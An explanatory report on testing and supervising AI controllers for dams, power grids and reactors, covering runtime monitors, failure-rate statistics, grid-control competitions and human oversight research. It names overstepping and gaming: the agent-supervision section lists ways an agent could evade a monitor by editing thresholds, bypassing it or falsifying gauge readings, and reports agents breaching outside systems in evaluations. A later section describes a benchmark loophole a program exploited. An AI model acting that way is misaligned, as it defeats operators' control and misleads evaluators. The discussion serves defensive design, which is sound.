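Engineers design trips on the assumption that the plant is safer stopped. This is usually true for a single generator, but the grid may need its output. Suppose demand exceeds supply by 500 MW and the frequency is falling. If a 600 MW unit trips to protect its turbine, the shortfall grows to 1,100 MW, and relays have to disconnect more customers. If many units have the same threshold, they may trip together, which can black out the region even if the threshold is sensible for each unit.

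No fixed gate position is always safe at a dam, so the backup has to keep controlling the gates. A designer who specifies only "return to safe state" has left out the difficult part, which is how the backup should control them.

The designers of Auto GCAS faced this problem and ranked its requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. For example, the system will not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing. An owner could likewise let a generator ride through a brief frequency dip and trip only when the danger to the turbine outweighs the danger to the grid. Someone has to agree the trip thresholds with the grid operator beforehand, because neither safeguard has the information to weigh both risks.

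### Safeguards that trip too often

The second requirement, not to interfere, took priority over preventing collisions because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead others to switch it off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Having an off switch increased the pilots' trust in the system.

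A dam monitor may have a worse record. If a real emergency occurs once in ten years and a false takeover once a month, operators will see 120 false takeovers for every real one. After the first few dozen, someone is likely to raise the threshold at which the monitor takes over, or disconnect it.

Owners can reduce false trips by requiring sensors to agree, but this makes the backup more likely to miss a real emergency. Suppose each of two high-water probes misses high water one time in 100, independently. If either probe can stop the pumps, the backup fails only when both miss, one time in 10,000. If both have to agree, it fails when either misses, about one time in 50. AmerenUE switched from the first arrangement to the second at Taum Sauk. A common compromise is to install three probes and stop the pumps when any two agree. This fails about one time in 3,400, and a single false signal still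 can't stop the pumps.

### Supervising a general-purpose AI agent

The Simplex proof assumes that the controller can affect the plant only through commands that the monitor checks. This is true of the microgrid's neural network, whose only outputs are two numbers. A general-purpose AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use a network, has other ways to affect the plant. It might send a command directly to the gate's field unit, raise the switching level in a settings file, or alter the gauge readings that the monitor receives. It could do this without intending harm. For example, an agent told to stop nuisance takeovers could find that editing the switching level is the quickest solution.

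OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. An owner therefore can't assume an agent will use only the interface it was given.

A separate gauge and computer are not enough if the agent can log in to that computer. The monitor, the backup and the protection system need a network that the agent cannot reach, and accounts whose passwords and keys it cannot read. The field unit should accept commands only from the monitor. Gauge data can travel to the agent over a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. Changing a threshold should require a person at the site, for instance to turn a key switch.

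Without such barriers, an agent with an operator's credentials would be in the same position as the intruders at Lake Risevatnet, where the valve responded to their commands as it would have to the owner's.

The separation has to extend to maintenance. If the same agent writes the learned controller and later updates the monitor's software, it can build the same misunderstanding about the reservoir into both. Using a second copy of the agent as the monitor has a similar weakness, because an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. The backup rule for the example reservoir needs only a gauge, a clock and a few lines of code that an engineer can check by hand and then lock.

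## Simulator tests, trial operation and rare failures

Proofs and safeguards make dangerous failures rarer, but an owner still needs evidence of how rare they are. The owner can measure this directly by running the complete system, safeguards included, and counting the failures. This works for faults that appear every week. But a dangerous failure at a dam or a reactor should happen less than once in a working lifetime, so most tests will record none, and that is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

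### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

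p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For a controller that runs continuously, n is the number of operating hours. To show a rate below 1e-5 dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit for SIL 1, a plant needs 300,000 hours without one, or about 34 years. To show a rate below 1e-8, the upper limit for SIL 4, it needs about 34,000 years. Thirty-four plants could collect the 300,000 hours in about one year, but only if they are alike and have no common cause of failure, such as a software update. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then fix the fault, they have changed the system, so strictly the count starts again.

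The reactor-control language model had no miss above 10 percent in 2,000 simulated manoeuvres, so the bound on the rate of such misses is 0.15 percent per manoeuvre. At that rate, a plant that changed power once a day might see one about every two years. The bound applies only to the normal conditions that Lee and colleagues simulated.

Emergency shutdowns and other on-demand functions are easier to test. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 simulated demands without a failure, or three weeks on one test rig at ten minutes each. An older report from STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, cites a national rule requiring a reactor's emergency shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000 demands. Showing this would take 300,000 demands without a failure, or nearly six years on the same rig.

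The test cases also have to resemble real demands. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, developed a statistical testing method based on such cases with the US nuclear regulator. A related paper, *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, applies such tests to the control system of an experimental loop at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. It points out that a software defect does nothing until particular conditions trigger it, including the history of the inputs, the program's internal state and its links to other computers. A test that feeds in one random reading at a time could run for years without triggering a defect that needs a certain sequence of readings.

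### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for this when counting failures. Suppose severe floods come in one week out of 10,000 and a dam's controller fails in a fifth of them, so the true failure rate is 2e-5 a week. An engineer can make the simulator produce a severe flood in one week out of ten, which is 1,000 times too often, and count each resulting failure as a thousandth of one. In 1,000 simulated weeks, about 100 have a severe flood and about 20 of those end in failure. These count as 0.02 failures in 1,000 weeks, which gives the correct rate of 2e-5 a week. An ordinary simulation would need about 50,000 weeks to produce one failure.

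The correction assumes the engineer knows how often severe floods come. If the true figure is one week in 3,000, the failure rate is more than three times the estimate, and further runs won't reveal the mistake. The method also helps only with the danger the engineer chose to make common. The other 900 weeks in the example had ordinary weather. Even if there were no failures in those weeks, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate as high as one in 300 ordinary weeks, about 170 times the estimate. The engineer needs some other reason, such as a proof, to believe that ordinary weeks are safe.

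In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses the disturbances, often using reinforcement learning. The program is rewarded for pushing the system towards a limit and penalised for using improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most likely way to make the system fail. Engineers don't have to guess the dangerous condition beforehand. But the method produces a list of failures, not a failure rate, and an empty list may only mean that the search was poor. For example, Damare and colleagues found 19 harmful input changes in the microgrid test, starting from 300,000 states. The network's failure rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because nobody knows how often such changes would occur in service.

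Both methods are also only as good as the simulator is in extreme conditions.

### From the simulator to the plant

Developers therefore move a controller towards the real plant in stages, each with more real equipment or data than the one before.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The controller's code | Failures in thousands of situations, including disasters | Errors in the simulator |
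| Hardware in the loop | The control computer and its connections, with a simulated plant | Late commands, lost signals | Errors in the plant model |
| Replay of plant records | Past measurements | Odd commands in situations that really occurred | How the plant would have responded |
| Shadow operation | Live measurements, with the commands going nowhere | Missing data, drifting sensors | How the plant would have responded |
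| Advisory mode | The plant's response to accepted advice | Whether the advice works | What would happen without the operator |
| Limited closed loop | Everything, within a narrow range | Effects on the equipment | Behaviour outside that range, rare failures |

Replay is limited because the records show only what followed the operator's actions. If the operator opened a gate at noon and the controller would have opened it at ten, the water levels recorded after ten no longer apply. Someone has to simulate what would have happened, which brings back the simulator's errors.

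A replay of historical days with the German grid operators revealed two problems that simulation on an artificial grid would not have. The software, an optimiser rather than a learned controller, looked for ways to reroute power to reduce redispatch, which means paying power stations to change their output to relieve overloaded lines. Over 71 days, with 24 hourly cases each, it cut simulated redispatch by about 7 percent, according to *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026). The operators then pointed out that some of the proposed actions might not be worth the effort of, for instance, coordinating with power plant staff. The data also included branches that nobody can switch.

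Replay needs many days of records. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tests another optimiser on two European grids, using one moment from a historical day for each. It warns that other moments on the same grid give "vastly different results".

Only simulation can supply the number of trials that the rule of three requires. A year of shadow operation is 8,760 hours, so even after a year without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3.4e-4 an hour, 34 times the highest rate SIL 1 permits. After three days without a failure in closed loop, the length of the Darmstadt heating trial, the rate could still be as high as 4 percent an hour. Shadow operation and closed-loop trials are still useful because they show whether the simulator resembles the plant. The Darmstadt trial revealed a shortfall in water temperature that the simulation had not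 predicted.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

The most developed public test of AI control for infrastructure is a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). RTE, the French transmission grid operator, started it in 2019. Entrants submit a program that controls a power grid simulated in five-minute steps by Grid2Op, an open-source package.

At each step the program receives the state of the grid and may act on it. It can switch lines on or off, or split a substation, where lines normally meet on a shared conductor called a busbar. Moving some of the lines to a second busbar turns one junction into two and reroutes the power. These topology changes cost almost nothing. Most editions since late 2020 also allow changes in generation, which are expensive. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and its power shifts to other lines, which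 may then overload too. The run ends when any customer loses supply.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the late 2020 edition of the competition, which attracted over 300 participants. In one track, an "opponent" disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and in the other, the share of renewable energy varied. The organisers tested each program on 24 undisclosed weeks. For each week, a program scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a program that does nothing, and 80 for reaching the end. The remaining 20 points rewarded lower operating costs, and nobody won any.

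A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. In the track with the opponent, there were 9 weeks out of 24 that no team completed, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high. Another team tuned its program too closely to the validation weeks, and its score was 10 points lower on the final weeks. To guard against this, the 2022 rules on the competition site CodaLab allow each team's last model to run only once on the private test data.

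van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the task and the winning methods changed.

| Edition | New difficulty | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Grid with 14 substations, topology changes only | Two reinforcement-learning programs |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations, about 65,000 possible actions, planned maintenance | Reinforcement learning, with a fixed rule for reconnecting lines |
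| Late 2020 | Attacks on lines, changing energy mix, up to 118 substations | A trained network proposes actions and a simulation picks one |
| 2021 | Program must raise an alarm when it needs an operator | Expert rules, a trained network and an emergency routine |
| 2022 | Energy mix with less than 3 percent fossil fuel | AlphaZero, a learned search through future moves, plus an optimiser for generation |
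| 2023 | Same task as 2022 | Reinforcement learning plus an optimiser for generation |

Learning alone explains little of this success. In late 2020, all top ten programs in each track simulated candidate actions before choosing one. A program without learning, which tried 200 preselected actions in simulation, came second in the track with the changing energy mix. Programs without learning also took second and third place in 2022.

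Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on the 14-substation grid. In four-week runs it survived an average of 98.4 percent of the steps, compared with 10.5 percent for doing nothing, and they describe the benchmark as effectively solved. They suggest that the program's ability may come more from search and physics-based rules than from the learned policy. The score comes from the best point of each training run, so it overstates the program's typical performance. Even at that score, if failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3 percent of runs failed, which would mean a blackout about every two and a half years on a real grid.

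*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with no learned decision rule. The team entered it in the 2026 challenge named after AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The grid has 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. The program lists promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks, and 99 percent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. Earlier versions with learned components did not perform detectably better.

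The team also ran 764 practice scenarios, switching off one component at a time. The complete program finished 706, doing nothing finished 152, and a published optimiser for generation and storage finished only 70 when it ran alone. But removing the optimiser from the complete program cut the total from 706 to 631. Its proposals were useful once the program checked each one in simulation, so testing the optimiser alone would have understated its value.

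### A loophole in the benchmark

The 2026 program also exploited the rules of the test. The simulated opponent schedules an attack about every 32 hours in each of three regions, but the benchmark cancels the attack if any line on that region's target list is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had their program keep one such line disconnected in each region whenever loading allowed. This reduced attacks across the practice scenarios from 2,378 to 62.

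A real storm can bring down a line when another is already down, so on a real grid the trick would remove spare capacity and prevent nothing. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the benchmark's rule. Without the trick, 679 of the 764 scenarios still ended well, so it was not the main reason for the program's success. That comparison kept part of the trick, a reluctance to reconnect lines that were already down, so the full effect may be larger. The final figure of 189 weeks out of 208 includes the trick, which an outsider who saw only that figure would not know.

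The result is also weak evidence of how often a real grid would fail. The opponent makes outages more common than usual and picks the most heavily loaded target four times as often as the least loaded one. This resembles importance sampling without the final correction. It is a fair way to rank programs, but nobody can convert the 19 failed weeks into a blackout rate. Even a perfect result on 208 weeks would allow, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of up to 1.4 percent a week under the same conditions. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that ten secret scenarios decided the first competition. A perfect result on those ten would allow a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

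### The gap to a real control room

Real operators follow a stricter rule than the one the competition sets. Under the N-1 standard, the grid must always be able to survive the loss of any single component. On the 2026 grid, this would mean checking 186 possible line failures, as well as generator failures, at every step. The competition penalises a program only if a failure leads to a blackout, so a program can score well while running the grid in a state that no operator would accept.

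Grid2Op also makes the job easier by handling voltage and the balance between supply and demand, as van der Sar and colleagues explain. In the 2020 edition, the program could see the complete state of the grid, with no faulty meters, and could simulate an action before committing to it. A control room's model of its grid is never that exact. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) add in *MARL2Grid-TR* that most earlier work trains a single program for the whole grid, though control is often divided among several parties. They offer a benchmark with multiple controllers.

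Real grids are also larger. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses records from the grid operator TenneT covering 1,659 substations. The German optimiser needed a median of 34 minutes of computing time per hourly case, though its developers have since made it faster.

The competitions are still a good software-simulation stage, because they are cheap and open and have quickly exposed weak methods. Marot and colleagues, several of whom work for grid operators, think the likely product is an assistant for operators rather than a fully autonomous system. Such an assistant would still have to go through the remaining stages, as well as tests with trained crews in a simulated control room.

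### When test results expire

A test result applies to one version of the controller on one version of the plant. Retraining produces a new controller, so the hours the old one ran without failure no longer count. If the owner of a coal plant retrains its system every three months, no version runs for more than about 2,200 hours, and the rule of three can never give an upper bound on the failure rate below about 1.4e-3 an hour. Ageing equipment has a similar effect even if the software stays the same. A clean record from the years when a gate hoist ran at full speed is weak evidence of how the system will perform when the hoist is worn.

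A program's surroundings can also change after training, and the 2020 competition deliberately tested for this distribution shift. Entrants trained on grids with 10 to 30 percent renewable energy, and the test weeks had 17, 22, 27 or 32 percent. Seven test weeks were not completed by any program, all of them at 27 or 32 percent. Only 32 percent was outside the training range, so staying inside the range did not guarantee success, though some of those weeks may have been impossible for any program.

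An owner can watch for such changes in two ways. Software can compare each new input with the training data and raise an alarm when a value, or a combination of values, is unfamiliar. It can also compare the plant with the model's predictions, as in the reservoir example. A single large error is easy to spot, but a slow drift hides in the normal scatter, so engineers add up the errors over time:

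S ← max(0, S + error − k)

The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h. Suppose the software predicts a boiler temperature every hour, and its errors average zero with a typical scatter of 1 °C. Then deposits build up in the pipes, and the average error rises to 1 °C. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, S grows by about 0.5 an hour and the alarm sounds after roughly 10 hours. In a healthy boiler, the same settings give a false alarm about every 39 days. Raising h to 8 delays detection to 16 hours but reduces false alarms to about one every two years. These figures assume that each hour's error is independent of the last. Errors in a real plant usually persist for several hours, so false alarms would be more frequent.

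The alarm shows only that the model no longer fits the plant. The controller may still be safe, but a cautious owner would return to advisory mode or conventional control while engineers investigate. If they retrain the controller, they have to repeat the tests that the change affects, including every scenario that an earlier version failed. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) reports that entrants in another grid competition had to submit untrained models, which the organisers trained from scratch before evaluating them. This tested the training procedure as well as the finished model.

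Comparing options on too few test scenarios can mislead. Whenever new data arrived, the 2026 grid program revalidated its choice of which lines to keep disconnected. It compared the current set with an alternative on ten scenarios and switched only if the improvement was statistically significant. During validation, the alternative led by 16.5 points on the ten scenarios, and the program adopted it. Over the 208 validation weeks, the gain was 0.78 points, which chance could easily explain. In the final phase, the alternative trailed by 4.2 points on that phase's ten scenarios, and the program kept the original set.

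## What goes wrong when operators supervise automation

The tests in the previous section mostly examined software on its own. In service, an operator will usually be able to reject an AI component's advice or take control from it, and owners often rely on the operator as a safeguard. Research on conventional automation since the 1980s has found several ways operators can fail in this role, some of them caused by the automation itself.

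### Dividing the work between person and machine

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, split a control task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Automation can do anywhere from a little to nearly all of the work at each stage. The table gives examples for a dam.

| Stage | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
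|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Displays every gauge reading | Selects the readings that matter and hides the rest |
| Analysis | Plots the recent water level | Forecasts the peak of the flood |
| Decision | Lists several possible gate openings | Picks one and goes ahead unless the operator objects |
| Action | Moves the gate while the operator holds a button | Moves the gate without help |

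The level of automation can differ from stage to stage. For example, software may forecast a flood on its own while the operator decides unaided how far to open the gates. Researchers say one system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more at some stage or covers later stages, and does no less at any other stage.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, look at the same division from the supervisor's side and distinguish four oversight modes.

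| Oversight mode | What the human does | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing during routine operation | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Steady running, predictive maintenance |
| In the loop | Approves each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service after a failure |
| In command | Sets the goals, the limits and the thresholds for escalation | Disasters, large outages, cyberattacks |

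A plant can use several modes at once, or switch between them. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend modes for each sector, but only for robots and vehicles, such as drones that inspect power lines. For energy, they recommend a human in or on the loop, and a human in command during a large outage. For water systems, a human on the loop is enough while a robot inspects a pipe or a dam, but a human should approve any decision that affects safety or supply. Hospitals should keep a human in the loop by default. Spacecraft can run routine operations automatically or with a human on the loop, because signals take too long to arrive.

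This mapping comes from a reading of law, standards and earlier research, not from experiments. It also gives people the most responsibility in a crisis, when, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, stress and information overload make their judgement worse.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it can't handle a situation. But when an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already and the plant needs unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average. Automation has taken away the routine work through which operators used to acquire that skill.

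As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors relied on skills learned in manual control, which later generations would not have.

Monitoring has a similar problem. An owner installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge suggested that a computer whose decisions people must check in detail should use methods they can follow, even if those methods are less efficient. A neural network makes this hard because it has no sequence of rules for the operator to trace.

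Her paper is an argument supported by the studies of its time and a few anecdotes, such as one about a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching to manual control. Its argument has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained even though equipment had become faster and more reliable.

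### How supervision breaks down

People who stop controlling a process by hand gradually lose their awareness of its state and their ability to control it, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. According to Bainbridge, an operator running a plant by hand keeps in mind predictions and decisions about what the plant will do next, and few raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor responding to an alarm has to start without it.

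Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. If a boiler springs a small leak, the level controller admits more feedwater, so the displayed level stays normal. The level falls only when the leak exceeds what the fully open feedwater valve can supply. By then the plant has been failing for hours, and the operator who takes over cannot increase the feedwater flow.

Watching more carefully doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

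Manual skill fades too, particularly the sense of when and how far to move a control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. The swings add work and make it harder to tell a fault in the plant from the effect of a clumsy correction.

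Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the software did not report it, and errors of commission, where the operator carries out wrong advice. Even careful operators can develop this bias, because checking a reliable system rarely finds an error. Suppose an AI aid makes 20 recommendations a day, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, and each takes five minutes to check. An error would occur about once every 50 days, and the operator would spend about 83 hours on checks to catch it. An operator who stopped checking would usually see no harm for weeks.

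False alarms push operators towards the opposite mistake of trusting the automation too little. If a monitor makes 120 false takeovers for every real one, as in the earlier dam example, operators have good reason to doubt each one. An aid that operators distrust can be worse than no aid. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance fell with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

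Mode confusion occurs when an operator is mistaken about which of an automated system's modes is active. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Flight 214 expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed on the approach to San Francisco, but it was in a mode that did not. The aircraft slowed, hit a seawall and crashed, killing three people. A dam with the runtime safeguards described earlier also has at least two modes, and an operator who doesn't know that the backup has taken over may misread the gate movements that follow.

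*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that specialists should concentrate on what the display shows the crew, because automation can work as designed and still contribute to an accident. In one classification of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, crews were out of the loop in 15 cases and misunderstood the automation in 7, with some cases in both groups. In 10, someone had selected the wrong mode or switched the automation off by accident. These counts can't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out every flight on which the crew coped.

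### The 2003 blackout

Bainbridge said that alarms must do the monitoring that people can't, and asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. The 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes such a failure. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system in an Ohio control room stopped working, and nobody there noticed for almost an hour and a half. About 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power in the blackout that followed.

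The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed at 2.14 pm without alerting the operators. Their screens still displayed the grid, so they assumed from the lack of alarms that nothing had changed. From 2.32 pm, staff at neighbouring organisations phoned with evidence of trouble, but the operators trusted their own system more. Between 3.05 and 3.41 pm, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected.

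At 3.42 pm, 88 minutes after the alarms had stopped, an operator told the company's computer staff that the system seemed to be seriously faulty. A fourth major line disconnected at about 4.06 pm. The overload then spread from line to line across the region and did most of the damage within about seven minutes. The Task Force estimated that this could have been prevented before the fourth line failed by disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2 percent of the demand eventually lost.

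Bainbridge suggested putting "alarms on alarms", and FirstEnergy's servers did something similar by automatically paging the computer staff when they failed. The alarms were still not working after the staff restarted a server at 3.08 pm, but the staff did not ask the operators about them and didn't know what the operators were missing.

The software failure was only one of the causes. The Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy for letting trees grow too close to its lines and for not understanding the weaknesses of its own grid. The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second view, had trouble with its analysis software on the same afternoon.

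### Evidence from the laboratory

Bainbridge's argument implies that as the degree of automation rises, people and machines together should perform better while the automation works but worse after it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The best-known evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA) on the same task. For every measure, the researchers ranked the versions by their results and calculated how well that ranking matched the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always gave a higher score, and −1 means that it always gave a lower one. Situation awareness is a person's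 knowledge of what the process is doing and where it is heading.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, although the workload result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the method uses ranks, it shows the direction of the effect but not how much performance fell.

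The sharpest contrast came from six experiments that compared software that only analyses the situation with software that also selects an action. The correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This led to the advice that people should keep a part in choosing actions if they may have to take over. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because judging from the individual results, it appears to be an average of only two experiments, both from the same research group.

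Another weakness is that students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. A student with an hour's practice has little knowledge of the process to fall back on when the software fails, unlike a licensed operator with years of experience. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and reported that their data supported some of the laboratory findings.

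### Licensed crews in nuclear simulators

The main challenge comes from research on nuclear control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four simulator experiments, three from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and one from the French utility EDF.

In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power, and operators had to help when systems failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the results for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop. A first screening left 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators seemed to be in the loop. After process experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

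An attempt to reproduce how experts had classified the scenarios in an older experiment cast doubt on the idea of a degree of automation. In 1998, the experts sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting by counting what the controllers, protections and automatic programs did in each scenario, and for how long. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

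The other two experiments varied the automation of operating procedures, the written steps that nuclear crews follow. At EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on failures, awareness or workload. The reported statistics imply only about six participants. One slide describes them as mostly engineers who worked alone, but another lists them as licensed operators.

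The strongest test used eight licensed three-person crews in a full-scope simulator at Halden, which reproduces the whole plant. Each crew worked with four degrees of procedure automation. In every run, the crew first tested a pressure-relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the system open again, and each time the crew had to notice the stuck valve and close another valve to isolate it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that with more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse, their workload did not fall, and their situation awareness rose.

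The published figures for awareness are inconsistent. The 2018 slides give a p-value of 0.05, at the edge of significance, while a later reply gives 0.01. Both say automation explained 30 percent of the variation in scores, but the test statistic on the slides implies about 11 percent.

Wickens and colleagues raise a more basic objection: the automation in this experiment never failed. The valve failed, and the procedure software kept supporting the crew. Software that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to one without contradicting the lumberjack effect. A proper test would have shut the software off or made it recommend a wrong step.

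In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson respond that this definition of failure is too narrow. They use three aviation events to argue that automation often fails in subtler ways than a sudden stop, such as acting on a bad sensor or continuing to work outside the conditions it was designed for. One of their firmest critics agrees that the stuck valve was a realistic test. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues propose a different classification based on how the person and the automation interact. Chiou's *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) discusses the limits of the concept as the system's boundaries widen.

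The critics also reject the measure of awareness. After each run, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been. Wickens and colleagues say this partly tests general knowledge of the plant, and that an operator can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the same fault kept returning during the run, so the operators had to keep track of it.

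Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real loss of performance. Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant difference in response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and 0.70). But the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that this was partly because the software was unfamiliar.

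The question is still unsettled. The Halden results are a good reason not to assume that licensed crews will behave like students, but they don't show that crews are immune. Other nuclear experiments, which compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, did find that more automation improved performance and cut workload while lowering awareness. All of this work also concerns software that follows written steps, which a trained crew can read and anticipate, whereas a crew has no such steps to read for a learned controller.

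### What a human in the loop needs

Human operators can recognise a situation that no designer foresaw and improvise a response, and many such rescues never appear in accident reports. Owners who propose an AI component often say that it will be safe because a human stays in the loop, but the operator can prevent harm only with enough time, sound information, the authority to act and the competence to choose the right action.

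Operators can't react quickly enough to intervene in the fastest control loops, such as a governor's. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Slower processes leave operators less time than they seem to. In the example reservoir, with the water at 99.5 metres, the gates must start to open within 53 minutes of the flood's arrival. Suppose the learned controller does nothing, and the operator notices after 25 minutes and takes another 20 to work out what is happening. That leaves 8 minutes to act. If the gauge may read 0.2 metres low, the gates must start to open within 20 minutes, which is 5 minutes before the operator notices the problem.

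Operators need information from a source other than the AI to check its output. An operator who sees only the AI's forecast and proposed gate opening can check whether the two are consistent, but not whether the forecast is right. Operators also need a sign that their displays and alarms are working, which FirstEnergy's staff lacked.

Operators need real authority to intervene, as well as an override button. Intervening usually causes definite disruption, while the disaster it prevents remains hypothetical. A FirstEnergy operator who had disconnected 1,500 MW of demand at 3.50 pm would have had to justify a local blackout, and if the disconnection had worked, nobody would have seen the larger one. Management has to commit beforehand to supporting such decisions, including those that turn out to be unnecessary. European law also requires the people who oversee high-risk AI to have authority,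 competence and training.

Bainbridge argues that an operator's competence depends on recent practice. Someone who earned a course certificate years ago may not be able to steady a boiler by hand today.

The operator needs all four conditions at once. If each held independently nine times out of ten, all four would hold together 66 percent of the time, and the operator would fail on about one demand in three. The lowest safety integrity level allows at most one failure in ten demands, which would require each condition to hold about 97.4 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and the conditions are not independent, because a fast emergency shortens the time available, fills the screens with alarms and is probably the situation the crew has practised least.

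Requiring approval can also create a hazard. If a dam's controller cannot open the gates until an operator approves, and the operator is busy, asleep or cut off by a failed telephone line, the gates stay shut while the reservoir fills. A designer who requires approval therefore has to specify how long the system waits for an answer and what it does if none comes.

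## Designing and testing operators and AI as one system

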